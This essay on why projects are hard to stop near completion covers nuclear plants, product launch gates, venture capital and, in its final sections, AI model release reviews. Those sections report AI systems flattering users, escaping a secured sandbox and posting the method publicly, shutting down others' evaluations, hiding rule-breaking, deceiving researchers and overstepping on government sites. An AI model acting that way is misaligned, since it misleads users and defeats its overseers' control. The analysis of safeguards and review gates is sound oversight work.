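Another company may yet finish V.C. Summer. In December 2025, Santee Cooper signed a preliminary agreement with Brookfield, an investment company that owns a stake in Westinghouse. Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion, and Santee Cooper would keep up to a quarter of the project. Engineers began inspecting and scanning the site in February 2026, and Brookfield has applied to connect the reactors to the grid in 2031, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026).

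Construction has not restarted. Santee Cooper announced in June 2026 that Brookfield was aiming for a final investment decision in the first quarter of 2028. Before then, the partners need to settle the licences and find an operator for the reactors. They expect a first cost estimate at the end of 2027, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026).

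In 2026, the American Nuclear Society repeated in *Joint venture formed with a focus on finishing Summer-2 and -3* that the builders had reportedly completed about 64 percent of the work by 2017. That percentage gives Brookfield little idea of what the rest will cost, and the new estimate has not yet arrived.

Like a company that takes over a rival's unfinished aeroplane, Brookfield did not pay for the earlier work, so sunk cost could not explain a decision to finish the reactors. It may simply expect to make a profit. The proposed price also shows how much a project's salvage value can change. SCANA could find no partner in 2017, but less than a decade later Brookfield is considering paying $2.7 billion for what the two utilities left behind.

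### The cancellations people remember

American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, and most are now obscure. People remember Zimmer and Shoreham because so much of the work was done. Yellow Creek in Mississippi, which TVA abandoned in 1984 when it was about 30 percent complete, according to Power Magazine, is little known. A list of famous cancellations therefore makes late stops look more common than they were.

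Press reports from the time suggest that utilities rarely abandoned nuclear plants that were nearly built. After many earlier cancellations in the industry, *Zimmer cancellation looms* still described Zimmer as potentially the first virtually completed nuclear plant that a utility would abandon. Five years later, the Los Angeles Times described Shoreham as the first completed American plant to close before it opened.

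A completion effect would make cancellations of nearly built nuclear plants rare, but so would sensible decisions. To tell which is responsible, researchers would have to examine every plant that reached a late stage, including those that opened with little attention. Suppose 50 plants reach 90 percent completion and two of them ought to stop. If the owners stop one of those two, the stop rate is only 2 percent, but the stopping strength, meaning the share of plants that ought to stop and do, is 50 percent. If ten ought to stop and the owners stop one, the stop rate and the fame of the cancelled plant would be the same, but the stopping strength would be 10 percent.

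## The last review before a product launch

A utility may decide on only one or two nuclear plants in a generation, but manufacturers decide whether to finish new products far more often. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) cites a survey in which half of the companies had launched at least 12 new products in five years. Many companies put every product through the same series of review gates, so their records could show whether the last gate stops fewer bad projects than the earlier ones.

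The common version of this process has five stages: a quick assessment of the idea, a detailed investigation that produces a business case, development, testing, and full production and launch. A gate comes before each stage. PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* describes the principle as incremental commitment. A company limits its spending while it still knows little about the project, and named gatekeepers apply agreed criteria before releasing each larger sum.

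By the launch gate, engineers have built and tested the product. The gatekeepers decide whether to pay for production and marketing, which Schmidt says is typically the most expensive stage. In most of the earlier cases, the remaining cost shrank as the work advanced, or at least seemed to. But a manufacturer can finish developing a product before spending most of the money. Releasing software or an AI model may cost very little by comparison.

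### Low stop rates and weak gates

Suppose a company starts 100 projects, 40 of them bad enough that it should stop them. Each of three gates stops half of the bad projects that reach it and none of the good ones.

| Gate | Projects reaching it | Bad projects among them | Projects stopped | Stop rate | Stopping strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Second | 80 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
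| Launch | 70 | 10 | 5 | 7% | 50% |

Reviewers stop a smaller share of projects at each gate, although they still catch half of the remaining bad ones every time. They stop few at the launch gate because few bad projects are left by then.

Later gates can also stop a smaller share of bad projects even if the reviewers don't change. Suppose 20 of the 40 bad projects have obvious faults, which each gate catches 80 percent of the time, and the other 20 have hidden faults, which each gate catches 20 percent of the time. The first gate stops half of the bad projects that reach it, the second stops 32 percent, and the launch gate stops only 24 percent because nearly all the bad projects left by then have hidden faults. A weaker launch gate therefore doesn't prove that people find it harder to stop projects near the end.

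Results after launch provide some of the missing information. In the first example, only 5 of the 65 products the company launches are bad, but real companies do much worse. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023) reports that about 60 percent of products approved for launch succeed, and the older studies that Schmidt reviewed found failure rates of around 40 percent in several countries.

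If a launch gate stops no good products and should have stopped every product that later fails, its stopping strength is the number of products it stops divided by that number plus the number that fail after launch. The table shows the results for 100 products that reach the gate if 40 percent of launched products fail.

| Products stopped | Products launched | Products that fail | Stopping strength |
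|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 38 | 12% |
| 20 | 80 | 32 | 38% |
| 29 | 71 | 28 | 51% |

To catch half of the eventual failures, the gate would have to stop nearly three products in ten.

This calculation makes launch gates look weaker than they are, because some products that fail were good bets. If launching a product costs $2 million and gives an even chance of bringing in $10 million, the company should launch it, even though half of such launches will fail. A fair test of a gate would use what the reviewers knew at the time, and researchers can control that information in an experiment.

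### One failing sensor, three reviews

Schmidt asked 285 business people in executive MBA programmes to judge a new car sensor at an imaginary electronics company. Top management required every sensor to make a profit and win 30 percent of the market. Participants reviewed the project after an early assessment, after development and testing, and after launch. The financial news got worse each time, though other news was good. At the first review, for instance, they read that the company's president had announced the sensor at a press conference.

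| | Early review | Launch gate | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% (forecast) | 24% (forecast) | 19% (actual) |
| Yearly profit or loss | $2.2m | $0.7m | −$1.5m |
| Already spent | $0.5m | $3.7m | $15.7m |
| Cost of the next step | $3.2m | $12m | $0.25m |
| Participants who would continue | about 77% | about 36% | about 42% |

Schmidt offered $200 for the best decisions and counted stopping before launch as the right answer. By that standard, stopping strength rose from 23 percent at the early review to 64 percent at the launch gate, whereas a simple completion effect would have made it fall.

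The figures participants saw can explain much of the change. At the early review, the next step cost $3.2 million and the product was going to earn $2.2 million a year, so continuing looked reasonable to anyone who didn't think ahead to the cost of launching. At the launch gate, the company had to spend $12 million to earn a profit of $0.7 million a year, so it would take 17 years to recover the money. Participants had a much better reason to stop at this point, but more than a third still wanted to launch.

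After launch, continuing cost only $250,000. But the sensor was now losing money, so even that sum was a poor investment unless participants expected sales to recover. Schmidt concluded that their willingness to continue had stayed about the same since the launch gate, although the product's prospects were clearly worse. This may be a sign of escalation, but the experiment can't show the cause because three things had changed at once: past spending had quadrupled, the next payment had fallen to almost nothing, and the product was finished.

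Schmidt also varied whether participants had chosen the sensor themselves or inherited it from a predecessor. At the early review, 84 percent of those who had chosen it would continue, compared with 69 percent of those who had inherited it. By the launch gate, this difference was no longer statistically significant. The type of product mattered more at that stage. 43 percent of participants would launch a highly innovative sensor, compared with 30 percent for a minor improvement, although the financial figures were identical.

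In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone made a similar comparison and suggested that managers are reluctant to stop developing a new kind of product because they are excited about it. Participants may also have been betting on a large success that the forecasts left out. Schmidt cites research in which highly innovative products were somewhat more likely to succeed than ordinary ones.

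Few other experiments follow a project over time. Meyer (2012) observes in *Early termination of failing projects* that researchers usually describe a simple project at a single point in time, to people who don't make such decisions for a living. Schmidt's participants averaged seven years of work experience, but only about 40 percent had spent a year or more in product development.

Not every experiment on product decisions has found escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested whether people would rather put more money into projects doing badly than into projects doing well. They found little sign of this among 365 people who made decisions about advertising and product design.

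### Rules and new decision makers

The best-known experiments on stopping a new product concern the period just after launch. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) asked senior executives whether to withdraw a failed product and found a strong bias towards keeping it. Schmidt describes a 1995 version of the research in which all 15 people in the basic condition, who had approved the launch themselves, kept the product on the market. People responsible for the launch also interpreted bad news as good 133 times and recognised it as bad only 3 times.

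Boulding and colleagues then tested five ways to reduce the bias. Neither better information nor having executives commit at launch to their own stopping rule helped much. A stopping rule set for them worked better, and bringing in a new decision maker when it was time to choose worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias completely.

People who write their own rule may choose a lenient one or feel free to revise it, which could explain why it helped less. A new decision maker has no earlier choice to defend, but might still want to finish a product that is close to launch. Conlon and Garland found that the completion effect occurred whether or not people were responsible for the project. Boulding and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens at a launch review, because the executives in them were deciding about a product that was already on sale.

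A fixed rule can backfire when a product only just misses it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes car valves. Some students read that a new valve had to win at least 25 percent of the market, while the others were given no such rule. The valve's share was 25.25 percent after one year but fell to 23.75 percent after two. Students given the rule were more likely to continue with the valve than students without it. Among students who had not approved the launch themselves, those given the rule also rated the company's objective as more attainable (5.6 versus 4.5 on a nine-point scale).

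Liang attributes this to the goal gradient, arguing that the 25 percent threshold became a goal of its own and the students thought the valve had almost reached it. A simpler explanation is that the threshold changed what the students compared the results with. A share of 23.75 percent seems close to a minimum of 25 percent, but looks like a failure compared with the company's more ambitious plans. Schmidt's participants may have reasoned the same way at the early review, where most continued with a forecast of 28 percent even though management required 30.

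In both experiments, the people who knew the threshold could ignore it. A company could remove that option by withdrawing any product that falls below the threshold unless a separate committee grants an exception. The committee might grant too many exceptions, but the project's managers would at least have to request them.

### What changes at the launch gate

Reviewers use different criteria at different gates. Hart, Hultink and colleagues (2003) surveyed companies in two countries for *Industrial companies' evaluation criteria in new product development gates* and found that product performance weighed heavily at the testing gates. Market potential, technical feasibility, product uniqueness and intuition counted for less as projects advanced. *Decision Gate 9*, a University at Buffalo digest of research on the gate around launch, reports a related pattern from a survey of 77 manufacturers,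 which typically used market-opportunity criteria early in the process and again after launch.

This division of labour makes sense if the early answers remain true. But if a rival has since brought out something better, reviewers who check only whether the product works will still approve the launch. The radar-proof aeroplane could have passed every flight test and still not been worth selling. Reviewers may therefore approve a bad project because nobody reopens the business case, even if they have no wish to see the project finished.

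By the time of launch, other people are also counting on the product. *Past the Tipping Point* (*California Management Review*, 2001) describes one such project, called X. With a few months left, X had serious design flaws, but engineers had designed other products to fit its dimensions, and the company's future plans assumed X would be on sale. Developers worked almost without a break for months, carrying parts to the testing stations by hand, while senior managers reviewed their progress every week.

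Such commitments can be a good reason to continue. If cancelling X would force the company to spend $3 million on redesigning other products, X has a salvage value of −$3 million, and launching it at an expected loss of $2 million is the cheaper choice. An announced date or a waiting customer also adds to the cost of stopping. However, a company often creates these costs itself by announcing a date before it knows whether the product is ready. By the launch gate, it can no longer choose freely, and managers who want to launch can exaggerate what a delay would cost.

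*Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting* (Statman and Caldwell, 1987) quotes executives who watched this kind of advocacy at Shugart, a disk drive maker. In August 1982, the finance staff argued for ending work on a new eight-inch drive. The head of the division responsible promised lower costs, and the project survived. In November, senior executives again discussed ending it. The marketing chief thought the decision to continue was emotional, made partly to give the team more time so that it would not "have to admit defeat". Shugart gave up in 1983, long after computer makers had designed competitors' drives into their machines.

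There are also reasons to expect the launch gate to be the strongest. Reviewers can examine the product and the results of customer trials, whereas at the first gate they have only an idea and a guess about the market. If the company wrote down its criteria before development began, reviewers can compare those results with a standard that nobody adjusted to suit the product. Stopping at this point can also still save a manufacturer a lot of money. In Schmidt's scenario, stopping at the launch gate would have cost the company the $3.7 million it had already spent, while stopping after launch would have cost it $15.7 million.

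Good evidence helps only if it reaches the reviewers, and some software studies suggest that teams may hide more bad news near completion. The expected saving also varies widely. A manufacturer facing a $12 million bill has a strong reason to examine a weak product closely. A software company that has announced a date and can release its product for almost nothing has much less reason, unless the release could cause harm. An outside body with a veto can help in such cases because its decision doesn't depend on the company's interest in stopping.

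### Venture capital, round by round

Venture capital firms usually finance a young company in several rounds, and before each round they can refuse to invest more. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examines how politics and institutions affect these decisions. As the rounds went on, the expected return on an investment fell, but firms became less likely to end it for poor performance.

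The drop in terminations alone would prove little, because earlier rounds should already have removed many of the bad companies. But that filtering should also leave better companies, as in the example with three gates, where the share of bad projects falls from 40 percent at the first gate to 25 percent at the second and 14 percent at the last. Because returns fell instead, the drop in terminations suggests that investors became less willing to stop.

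Part of this has an innocent explanation. Later investors pay more for their shares because less about the company is uncertain, so they should expect a lower return. But Guler points to politics and reputation. Investors want to look good in front of their colleagues, dislike admitting defeat and give too much weight to money already spent, even though they are experienced and stand to profit from good decisions.

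None of these reasons depends on the company being nearly finished. A company in its fifth round may be no closer to a working product than it was in its third, even though the money and relationships have kept accumulating. Guler's results are therefore stronger evidence that willingness to stop declines over successive reviews than that being close to completion causes the decline.

Guler's doctoral thesis, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found no difference in how well venture capital firms managed successful investments, but significant differences in how well they ended failing ones. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at this, and ending bad investments at the right time predicted long-run performance. If all firms were already stopping at the best moment, these differences would not exist.

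### How share prices react when companies stop

Share prices offer another way to judge whether companies stop too late, because they reflect what outsiders expected managers to do. Suppose shareholders know that a division is losing money and expect its managers to waste another $2 million before closing it. If the managers announce the closure today, the company becomes worth $2 million more than shareholders had thought. If shareholders had instead expected managers to close each operation as soon as it stopped being worthwhile, the announcement would not raise their estimate of the company's value, and could lower it by revealing that the operation was in worse shape than outsiders knew.

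Statman and Sepe (1989), in *Project Termination Announcements and the Market Value of the Firm*, tested this on American companies that had reported large losses from discontinued operations between 1969 and 1983. They excluded operations that the company had sold and announcements that coincided with other important news, which left 70 closures. They measured how much each company's shares gained or lost, relative to the market, on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported the closure and the day before.

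The shares gained 1.24 percent on average. The average gain was 4.0 percent for the 11 operations whose problems the newspaper had reported in the previous three years, compared with 0.7 percent for the other 59. The argument predicts this difference, because shareholders who already knew the bad news had only the good news left to learn.

In 1981, Lockheed's shares rose 18 percent the day after it announced that it would stop making the L-1011 airliner, according to Statman and Caldwell. Texas Instruments' shares rose 22 percent when it abandoned home computers in 1983, but the case did not qualify for the sample because the company announced further losses at the same time.

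Reactions varied considerably around the average, with shares rising after only 40 of the 70 announcements, and the largest effect is based on 11 companies. Statman and Sepe mention other studies with different results. One found no reaction to abandonments on average. In another, share prices fell when a company closed its first plant and did not change significantly when it closed later ones. De Bondt and Makhija found that prices fell when utilities cancelled nuclear plants, though regulators' treatment of the costs may have caused the drop.

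Statman and Sepe's evidence suggests that shareholders expect managers to hold on to losing operations too long. But the operations in their sample were already running, so the delay came after launch. When a company cancels a product at the launch gate, outsiders may never have heard of the product, in which case the cancellation won't affect the company's share price.

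## AI release decisions, 2025 to 2026

Companies seldom explain publicly why they cancelled a product before launch, but some AI developers publish accounts of how they tested a new model and why they released it or held it back. These accounts are self-reported and cover only a few decisions, but they are useful because they record what reviewers knew before deciding.

A developer reviewing a finished AI model has already paid to train it. The developer needs no factory to sell the model, although running it for customers costs money, and can withdraw it within a day or so. These facts make a release easier to approve than the launch of a car part. But a popular model reaches hundreds of millions of people, and it may also harm people who have never used it.

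### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, as it did every few months. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had tested several changes separately and each had looked like an improvement. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the model. Together, the changes made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

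OpenAI did not catch the update's sycophancy in its launch review. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The review had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model.

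OpenAI then had to decide whether the experts' unease alone was reason enough to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had reacted well to it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the fault was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around that time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

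A larger A/B test might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and as one of the measures in such tests, and a model that has learned to win approval will probably score well on a measure of approval.

The experts raised their doubts when OpenAI's update was nearly ready, and a wish to finish could have made those doubts easier to dismiss. But OpenAI's account suggests that it gave measurements more weight than the experts' impressions, which would have led it to dismiss the doubts at any stage. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests of deception and similar problems mainly to track progress. Waiting would also have had few drawbacks, since users already had a working version. To find out whether being close to release mattered, we would need to know whether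 OpenAI would have acted on the same doubts if the experts had raised them a month earlier.

OpenAI changed its review afterwards. It promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. Reviewers now have better grounds for stopping a launch, but they still have to judge how much unease is too much. A rule set in advance, such as holding any update that a quarter of the experts object to, would make that unease harder to explain away.

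### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its finished model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

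Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the company to hold back the model, because the company had judged those risks to be low. A developer can therefore hold back a finished model for reasons outside its written criteria.

However, the hold was only partial. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February and found it very valuable, and the partners could use it too. The company said in April that it hoped eventually to offer models this capable to all its users. Holding a model back on those terms gives up much less than cancelling it, and even someone who strongly wanted to finish could accept it.

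Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older, less capable model answers flagged requests, which happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted safeguards that also catch harmless requests because it wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly".

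Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a public version in less than three months. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing reflected greater confidence in the new safeguards. Some evidence supported that confidence. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

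Better safeguards may have made the release reasonable, or the company may have been eager to release and become satisfied too easily. In April, Anthropic had asked for safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", a standard that leaves a lot to judgement. If it had also stated how much testing the safeguards had to withstand, outsiders could have checked whether the standard changed as the launch approached.

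Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version for selected partners. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

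The government lifted the order on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary explained that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The order shows that an outside veto can stop a model even after it has passed the launch gate. It is hard to judge whether this veto was justified, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

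### Held back weeks before launch

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

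The reports differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont described a delay and Gangwar a cancellation, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, reviewers had stopped a launch with only weeks to go. The researchers' objections had succeeded, unlike the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

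However, OpenAI had unusually good reasons to stop. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers already had a similar product. It had also just paused some of its training after disclosing misbehaviour by its AI agents, and another incident could have been very damaging. Deceiving researchers is also a much more definite fault than seeming slightly off. The case shows that a developer can stop a nearly finished project when the evidence is strong and the alternative is good, but not what happens when the evidence or the alternative is weaker.

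In July 2025, OpenAI had also delayed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so a rollback like the one for GPT-4o isn't possible. The last review before release is therefore the developer's final chance to prevent harm, which makes a delay more valuable than it would be for a model the developer can withdraw.

Outsiders can't calculate a stop rate from these cases because they don't know how many models passed the launch gate without an argument, or how many were quietly abandoned earlier.

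### Gates before release

An AI model can do damage before its release because it may run code, use tools and reach other computers while developers train and test it, so some reviews now take place much earlier than the final decision to launch.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't intend to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

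OpenAI paused some of its own work several times in 2026. In July, it paused staff access to a model for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It also paused some work with its most advanced models after a cyberattack involving its AI and the startup Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

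On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest risk level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra that month, with stronger safeguards. The threshold therefore set conditions for continuing, much as an ordinary gate may change a project without stopping it.

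In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond what they were asked to do on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. By November, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

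| Point of intervention | Harm it can prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During training and evaluation | Attacks or escapes from the research environment | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |
| Before staff use | Damage to the developer's own systems | Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview in February 2026 |
| Before release | Harm to customers and the public | OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra |
| After release | Further harm | OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update |

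An early review can also save more money. Suppose training a model costs $300 million. If reviewers discover a serious fault after the developer has spent $100 million, stopping saves the other $200 million. Stopping at the launch gate saves almost nothing, so the developer needs some other reason to act on the fault. But reviewers at an early gate must judge a model that is still changing, and they may stop one whose faults later training would have fixed.

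OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about whether it would abandon a nearly finished model. A pause delays the goal without removing it, and in September the company said it expected to pause again in future. Managers who badly want to finish can accept a safeguard that lets work resume but still resist one that ends the project.

Outside assessors may give reviewers better information. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could make it harder for a development team to conceal problems. But assessors can strengthen a gate only if whoever has the power to stop the model acts on what they find.

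### How long testers get

Developers publish some figures on testing time, but they measure it in different ways.

| Test | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety review before staff used Mythos Preview widely | 24 hours |
| Staff use of Mythos Preview before its restricted release | 6 weeks |
| All attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch | thousands of hours, over several weeks |
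| The search for jailbreaks by outsiders who could earn rewards | more than 1,000 hours |
| The UK AI Security Institute's initial test of Fable 5 | a "brief" window |

A total of 1,000 hours can cover one week if 25 people work 40 hours each. After the launch, 10,000 people each spending an hour trying to defeat the safeguards would put in ten times that effort in one evening.

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows what a short test can miss. The company had previously let staff use a new model as soon as it seemed ready, but it introduced the review because this model was so capable. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel, including attempts to make the model steal its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The group found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended that staff start using the model.

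Staff and testers later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down similar ones that belonged to other people.

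Anthropic acknowledged that the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviour. The small group could not reproduce the variety of real work, the automated tests could not easily imitate very long sessions, and the deadline led people to look for blatant failures. This review was the first check before staff could use the model, six weeks before the restricted release, so it was probably not short because that release was close. Anthropic responded by adjusting the model's training and continuing, judging the remaining risk manageable.

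Rare faults are hard to find even with more time. Anthropic observed attempts to cover up rule-breaking in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. When it monitored coding sessions, it found clear cases at a rate below 1 in a million. If a fault appears independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that testers will see it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

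| Sessions examined | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 million | almost 100% | 95% |

Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test sessions to assess Mythos Preview. Because targeted tests try to provoke faults, they should find them sooner than the same number of ordinary sessions would, if testers know what to provoke. But even careful reviewers with no desire to finish the project can approve a model with a rare and serious fault. If the model runs a million sessions a day after release, a 1-in-a-million fault will appear about once a day.

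Being close to launch can also contribute to gaps in the evidence, because managers who are eager to launch may cut the last tests short to keep to a date. Comparing each test's planned length with its actual length would help show whether this happens. If the developer had planned only a day of testing from the start, closeness to launch would be a poor explanation.

### Harm to other people

A developer can make a harmful decision without misjudging anything. In an invented example, a model needs another $5 million before release and will bring in $500 million. The expected harm from releasing it is $800 million, but the developer will bear only $50 million of that through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs.

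The model has no salvage value, so the developer compares its gain from releasing with zero. That gain is $500 million − $5 million − $50 million = $445 million. For everyone combined, releasing produces a net loss, since $500 million − $5 million − $800 million = −$305 million.

The launch gate fails here even if the reviewers know every figure and have no attachment to the project, and it would fail earlier as well. With $300 million still to spend, the developer expects to gain $150 million by continuing, while the total loss would be $600 million. Under the completion effect, by contrast, people would become less willing to stop as they near the end when nothing else has changed.

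The developer's share of the harm can be small because it has limited money. Suppose the $800 million in expected harm comes from a 1 percent chance of an $80 billion disaster. If the developer can pay at most $5 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment is 1 percent of that, or $50 million, and other people would bear the rest. Stopping at the launch gate would be better for the developer financially only if it had to bear more than $495 million of the $800 million, or about 62 percent.

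These totals use revenue to measure the model's benefits, which is a simplification. Customers may value the model at far more than they pay. If their extra benefit exceeded $305 million, releasing the model would be worthwhile overall. Some of the revenue may also come from a competitor's customers, who would gain little by switching.

Safeguards can change the comparison. In the next table, the developer can delay release and spend another $20 million improving them. The delay costs $40 million in revenue, but the better safeguards reduce the expected harm to $100 million. The developer again bears one-sixteenth of that harm.

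| | Release now | Release later with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500m | $460m |
| Remaining cost | $5m | $25m |
| Expected harm | $800m | $100m |
| Harm the developer bears | $50m | $6m |
| Developer's gain | $445m | $429m |
| Total gain or loss | −$305m | +$335m |

Waiting is much better overall, but the developer earns $16 million more by releasing at once. A law, or managers who care about other people, could lead it to wait. A company that takes the overall result seriously might start with a restriction and then release with safeguards, as with Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A company that cares only about itself might do the same if it expects misuse of its model to be very expensive for it.

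### Competition and nearness

The $40 million lost through delay could come from customers who go to a rival. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and offering some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Leading AI companies had also signed a joint letter about pacing development. If rivals also waited, each company would lose fewer customers by waiting, which would weaken the argument for releasing immediately.

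A rival can also change how much harm a release adds. If $700 million of the $800 million in harm would occur anyway because a competitor is about to offer a similar model, releasing this one adds only $100 million, and the total becomes a gain of $395 million. Anthropic argued similarly about Fable 5, saying that other models could already find the flaws that worried the government. Such comparisons can be accurate, but if each company assumes the other will release, both may release when they could have agreed to wait.

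A developer can approve a flawed model for release because of a wish to finish the project, but also because of competition, short testing or harm that falls on others. A researcher who can change one of these influences at a time can tell them apart, because they predict different results.

| Explanation | A change that should lead to more stops |
|---|---|
| Nearness | Showing reviewers the same evidence when the model is less complete |
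| Competition | Removing the threat of a rival's launch |
| Short testing | Giving testers more time to find faults |
| Harm to others | Making the developer pay for more of the harm |

The developers' accounts don't show whether being nearly finished made a project harder to stop. The experiments that established the completion effect used students, bank managers and other professionals, who made decisions about aeroplanes, buildings and business software. AI developers plausibly have the same tendency, but these cases don't show how strong it is.

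An experimenter could ask people who review AI models to decide whether to continue with an imaginary one. Half would read that its training was 50 percent complete and half that it was 95 percent complete. Both groups would see the same fault, remaining cost, expected revenue, rival's launch date and harm to others. The chance of fixing the fault before release would also have to be the same, since reviewers might otherwise continue with the half-trained model in the reasonable hope that further training would fix it.

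Companies that review models at several stages could look for the same pattern in their own records by comparing how often reviewers stopped a model for a given kind of fault before staff use and before release. The comparison would be rougher, because a fault that is tolerable among a few hundred employees may be unacceptable among millions of customers. Reviewers should therefore be stricter before release. If they let more faults through at that stage, possible reasons include how close the model was to completion and pressure from customers and rivals.
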